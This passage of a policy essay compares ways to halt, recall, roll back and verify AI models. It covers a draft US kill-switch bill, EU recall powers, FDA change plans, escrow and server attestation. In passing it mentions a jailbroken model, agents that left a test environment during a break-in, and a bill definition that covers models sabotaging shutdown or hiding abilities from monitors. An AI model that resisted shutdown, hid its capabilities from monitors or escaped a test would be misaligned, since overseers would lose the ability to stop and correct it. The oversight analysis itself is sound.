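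The department would have to write rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, requiring these companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The department would also have to "consider" graduated measures, which could include slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version would help customers most. If a hospital's model became dangerous after an update, the hospital could go back to a version its staff had already checked. This works only if the company keeps the old version ready to run, with enough chips for everyone who needs it. The draft doesn't directly require that, and the department could consider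 the idea and then leave it out.

The emergency power belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. Once the Homeland Security Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must then notify users as far as practicable and preserve the model's weights and the records of how it ran, which investigators and courts might need as evidence. The Secretary must report the order and the reasons for it to Congress, which would be more open than the Commerce Department's private letter in June.

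A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company must obey the order in the meantime. It also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Penalties are up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that defied an emergency order for all seven days of the reconsideration process would risk a penalty of up to $140 million.

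This arrangement allows a fast stop, but it makes the Secretary the first to review his or her own order. The draft sets no expiry date for the order and no deadline for the court, and it gives customers who lose the model no way to appeal. Congress could make each order lapse after, say, five days unless a judge extended it, which would limit the power without delaying a stop.

### Would it have covered the incidents of 2026?

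*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the June order against Anthropic and the Hugging Face break-in, though the bill's definition of a covered incident fits neither very well. Lieu argues that the order shows why the bill is needed, since the federal government had to improvise with a trade law that had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options".

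| Covered incident | Did the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 qualify? |
|---|---|
| The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown | No. Anthropic switched it off the same evening |
| The model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage | No such harm is known |
| The model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | Nobody is known to have alleged this |
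| Loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | Arguable |

A determined official could stretch the draft's definition of lost control to cover many jailbreaks, because its examples include a model that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context", and a jailbroken model does something its developer told it not to do. That reading would be strained, because a person was directing Fable 5 the whole time. The definition also excludes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's faults) and other structured testing, and Amazon's researchers may well have been testing when they found the method. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

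The emergency power applies only after an incident, not when there is only a serious risk. The suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos would not fit any of the four categories either, so the Secretary would probably have lacked clear authority in June. The Commerce Department could still have used export law, because the draft does not limit that power. Congress could add dangerous capabilities to the definition, but without a severity threshold, almost any jailbreak might justify a shutdown.

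The draft may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the exclusion for red-teaming ended when the agents left the test environment, since the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion for "other structured testing" has no such condition. It is also unclear whether the draft covers the unreleased model, because the requirement to serve third parties appears in the definition of a company, not of a system. In an emergency, the company would probably stop the agents before anyone settled these questions.

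The bill only partly covers downloadable weights. A large cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model could be covered, and would have to be able to stop its own service. A developer that only publishes files might not be covered, since a download may not count as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service. In either case, nobody could shut down the downloaded copies. If the department's rules required that ability, they would effectively ban covered companies from publishing weights. The draft requires the department to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions, but doesn't settle the matter. Lieu's argument for urgency in August was about hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

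In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. If Congress doesn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The European recall power

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request that a provider correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, while a recall also aims to take customers' existing systems out of service. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

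The Commission can act before anyone dies or control is lost. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond first, but it can skip this wait in an urgent case. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue" and make the company's promises binding. This procedure would have given Anthropic a better chance to present its tests of weaker models than it had in June. But if the danger had been real and the Commission had not treated it as urgent, attackers would have had the model for another two weeks.

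A recall under the AI Act covers the European market, so an American supplier could comply by closing European accounts while still serving everyone else. A recall of an open-weight model could stop further publication but not remove existing copies. The Commission appears not to have recalled a major model yet. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

For high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets benefits, the AI Act requires a way for the person overseeing the system to halt it safely. This lets the customer's staff stop their own system without cutting off anyone else. They can't stop other customers' systems, so the public still needs someone who can act on the model as a whole.

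### Agreeing on routine updates in advance

Recalls and shutdowns are for emergencies, but most updates are not urgent, and customers mainly want to know what to expect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI agree with it on future changes before they sell a device. Congress created a legal basis for these "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then ship changes that follow the plan without a new application.

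In Ferrario and Hatherley's hypothetical stroke system, the supplier retrained the model after hospitals upgraded their scanners. A plan could have let the supplier put the new version into use only if it still found at least 90% of the patients who needed a transfer, and if its transfer rate for patients over 75 moved by no more than three percentage points. Someone must still think of patients over 75 beforehand, but if the supplier leaves them out of the plan, the FDA's reviewers now have a chance to notice.

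These plans stop a maker from using a promised routine update to make a quite different change. They don't prevent harm that the agreed tests fail to measure, and the maker usually runs those tests itself. They can make routine updates faster because the review happens only once. A maker can pull a dangerous version without waiting for permission, but if it corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk, it must report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting.

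The FDA has authorised devices with such plans, but they suit a general-purpose model less well. The maker of a stroke system can list the errors that matter because the system has one purpose, but OpenAI can't do that for everything people ask ChatGPT. A customer could still write a similar plan for its own use of a model. The benefits office, for example, could require that no update raise the share of complete claims marked as incomplete by more than one percentage point.

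From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must normally supply the fixes free and, where technically feasible, separately from changes to features. Users must be able to postpone automatic security updates or easily opt out of them. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

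Separating repairs from other changes would let customers accept the repairs and refuse the rest, which would remove one of the main ways a supplier can impose unwanted features. A supplier can often issue a safety classifier or a patch to the surrounding software separately. Repairs to the weights are harder to separate, because a training run that removes one weakness may also make the model stricter or less accurate, and the supplier can say that separation wasn't feasible. The act also mostly excludes services that are only used over a network. It may cover a hosted model that is a necessary part of a product, such as a voice-controlled appliance, but it probably wouldn't cover the benefits office's rented model.

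### What a contract could add

Contracts can cover some of these gaps. The benefits office could ask for 90 days' notice before a change of model and a pin that covers the system prompt, routing and classifiers as well as the weights. It would have to accept an exception for emergencies, or the supplier couldn't block the overdose instructions that caused the trouble. A reasonable exception might let the supplier tighten a classifier immediately, but require it to explain the change within 24 hours and restore the old setting after 14 days unless an independent reviewer agreed that the danger remained.

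Such terms would stop silent updates if the supplier kept its promise. The office would still struggle to detect a breach, and a government order could override the contract. Pinning safeguards also creates a security problem, because attackers would look for customers still using the older, weaker classifiers. Suppliers therefore have good reason to limit full pins to customers whose users they can identify.

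Rollback is relatively cheap. Keeping one copy of a large model's old version running for 90 days after an update would cost about $104,000, based on the earlier estimate of $420,000 a year. If 100 customers shared that copy, each would pay around $1,000. A dependable service would need spare copies, and a big customer would need many more chips. Even so, a group of hospitals might find this much cheaper than checking dozens of workflows in a hurry. Microsoft's published terms already allow some rollback, but a small customer has little chance of negotiating more.

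In an escrow arrangement, the supplier deposits its code or weights with a third party, who releases them to the customer if a stated event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or an end to service without the promised notice. Businesses have long used escrow for ordinary software. For an AI model, the deposit must also include the system prompt, the classifiers and the software that runs the weights, along with a licence to use them. The third party should periodically run the model from the deposit and compare its answers with those of the live service. Otherwise, the customer may not discover that a file is missing until an emergency.

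The supplier would object that every extra copy gives thieves another target. That objection is serious for a model like Mythos 5 but much weaker for one that drafts letters. A court or minister could also forbid the third party to release the deposit, so a customer who fears foreign sanctions should choose a third party outside the supplier's country, if export law allows it. Leading developers don't seem to offer escrow of their closed models' weights as a standard term. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but this isn't escrow because Anthropic keeps them itself and decides whether anyone may use them.

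### Who must approve a release?

The measures so far mostly rely on the supplier to follow a rule, but release controls can make some breaches technically difficult. The simplest control requires at least two people to approve a change before the production system will accept it. This blocks a lone employee or a thief with only one account, and is normal practice in much of the software industry. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its weights required authorisation from two people.

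Requiring two employees to approve an update doesn't block a decision by the company, because the chief executive, or a government with power over the company, can tell both to approve it. Administrators can also remove the rule, as the LiteLLM attacker did with another release restriction, so changing the rule should also require several approvals.

A developer could go further and give one of the approvals to an outsider, such as an evaluator who already works inside the company, so that management couldn't release a new version alone. But the outsider would have to understand the update, be available at any hour, and resist pressure from a company that can end the arrangement. No leading developer is known to have given an outsider such a veto. It would be most useful for new weights, where a day's delay seldom matters, and least useful for an urgent change to a classifier. If the developer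 may skip the approval in an emergency, the outsider should review the change soon afterwards and be able to have it reversed.

At a later stage, signatures can show whether a model's files have changed since the publisher signed them. The publisher signs a list of the files' hashes, and the customer's software checks the files against it before loading them. The chipmaker Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, and an industry group published a common format for such signatures that year. As with ordinary software, the check blocks files swapped in by an intruder but not harm done before signing, such as training the model to have a hidden loyalty. The check takes little time, but a customer can switch it off.

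### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Customers of a hosted model receive no files to check, but attestation can give them evidence of what the supplier's computers are running. Apple built the best-known example, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It announced the system in June 2024, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Apple adds a hash of each server software release to a public log.
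2. When a server starts, a protected part of its chip measures the software and signs the result with a key that belongs to that machine.
3. The user's phone receives the signed measurements and checks that they match a release in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

An outside company relays the phone's request to Apple's servers and hides the phone's network address, which makes it hard for Apple to steer one person's requests to a particular machine. Apple also designed the servers to delete the data after answering and to give its own engineers no way to log in and read it.

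Suppose a court ordered Apple to secretly alter the servers to record one person's requests. A server running the altered software would fail the phone's check unless Apple added that release to the log, where outsiders would see a new entry. Researchers could then study the software and might find the recording function. This protects against secret, targeted changes much better than the iPhone's signature check did in 2016, when the phone would load anything Apple signed.

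The log makes a change visible but doesn't prevent it. Apple promises to publish the software for each release within 90 days of logging it, so a harmful release could run for weeks before outsiders could examine it. Researchers who had the release might still overlook a fault. If the harmful behaviour came from the weights, they would face the same difficulties as in testing downloaded models. Apple also designs the chips, signs the server software and writes the phone software that checks whether a server's software is logged. It could ship an iPhone update that accepts unlogged servers, though an update sent to every phone would be harder to hide.

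A developer such as OpenAI could use attestation to show that all its customers, including auditors, get the same weights. That would expose a host that secretly substituted a cheaper model, as long as the measurement included the weights and the customer's software checked it. Attestation would be less effective against a supplier that treated auditors differently, because an approved program can include instructions to handle particular accounts differently. Outsiders would need to read the program to rule that out. Meta and Google have built related systems for some of their AI features, but leading hosted models are not yet normally used with attestation.

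A public log hardly slows an urgent repair, since adding an entry takes little time. It is the privacy Apple combined with the log that conflicts with central correction. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and respond to jailbreaks. A supplier whose servers deleted every request immediately would be much less likely to notice an attack. It could run an automatic classifier inside the protected servers, but its staff couldn't read the conversations afterwards to find what the classifier had missed. For the most dangerous models, a supplier could log and attest its software while still keeping requests for a limited time.

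### The measures compared

The delays in this table are for an urgent stop or repair.

| Measure | Abuse or failure it blocks | What it leaves open | Who could override it | Delay | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central halt system | A model or agent that keeps running after someone detects a danger | Wrongful stops | Whoever controls the system | Up to 35 seconds in OpenAI's research | Yes |
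| AI Kill Switch Act | A company that can't or won't stop its model | Orders on a pretext; downloaded copies | Secretary of Homeland Security; a court can review | None for an appeal, but the Secretary must first find that an incident occurred | No, in committee in late November 2026 |
| EU recall power | A provider that refuses to correct a dangerous model | Downloaded copies; users outside the EU | European Commission; EU courts can review | Usually at least ten working days, less if urgent | In force, apparently unused on a major model |
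| FDA change plan | Medical updates outside the agreed limits | Harms the tests don't measure | FDA; a maker that misreports its tests | None for urgent removals, which the maker reports afterwards | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Abandoned products; unwanted features bundled with security fixes | Most purely hosted models; changes a maker can't separate | A maker that pleads technical difficulty, subject to regulators | Little, unless users postpone the fix | Reporting duties now, most others from December 2027 |
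| Notice, pinning and rollback | Silent or sudden changes | Breaches the customer can't detect | Supplier in an emergency; a government order | None with an emergency exception | Partly, in published terms |
| Escrow | Loss of the model when a supplier fails or leaves | Theft; missing parts; a lack of chips | The third party; a court or government | None for the supplier; the customer needs time to start its copy | Common for software, apparently not for leading closed models |
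| Several people's approval | A lone insider or one stolen account | Decisions by management | Management, administrators or a government | Minutes or hours, unless one person may stop the model | Yes, inside companies |
| Signed models | Files altered after publication | Harmful training before signing | Keyholder; a customer who skips the check | Almost none | Yes, for some downloadable models |
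| Attestation with a public log | Secret changes to servers, especially for one target | Harmful releases that the supplier logs openly | Whoever controls the chips and the checking software | Almost none, but deleting requests makes misuse harder to detect | Yes, at Apple and for some other companies' features |
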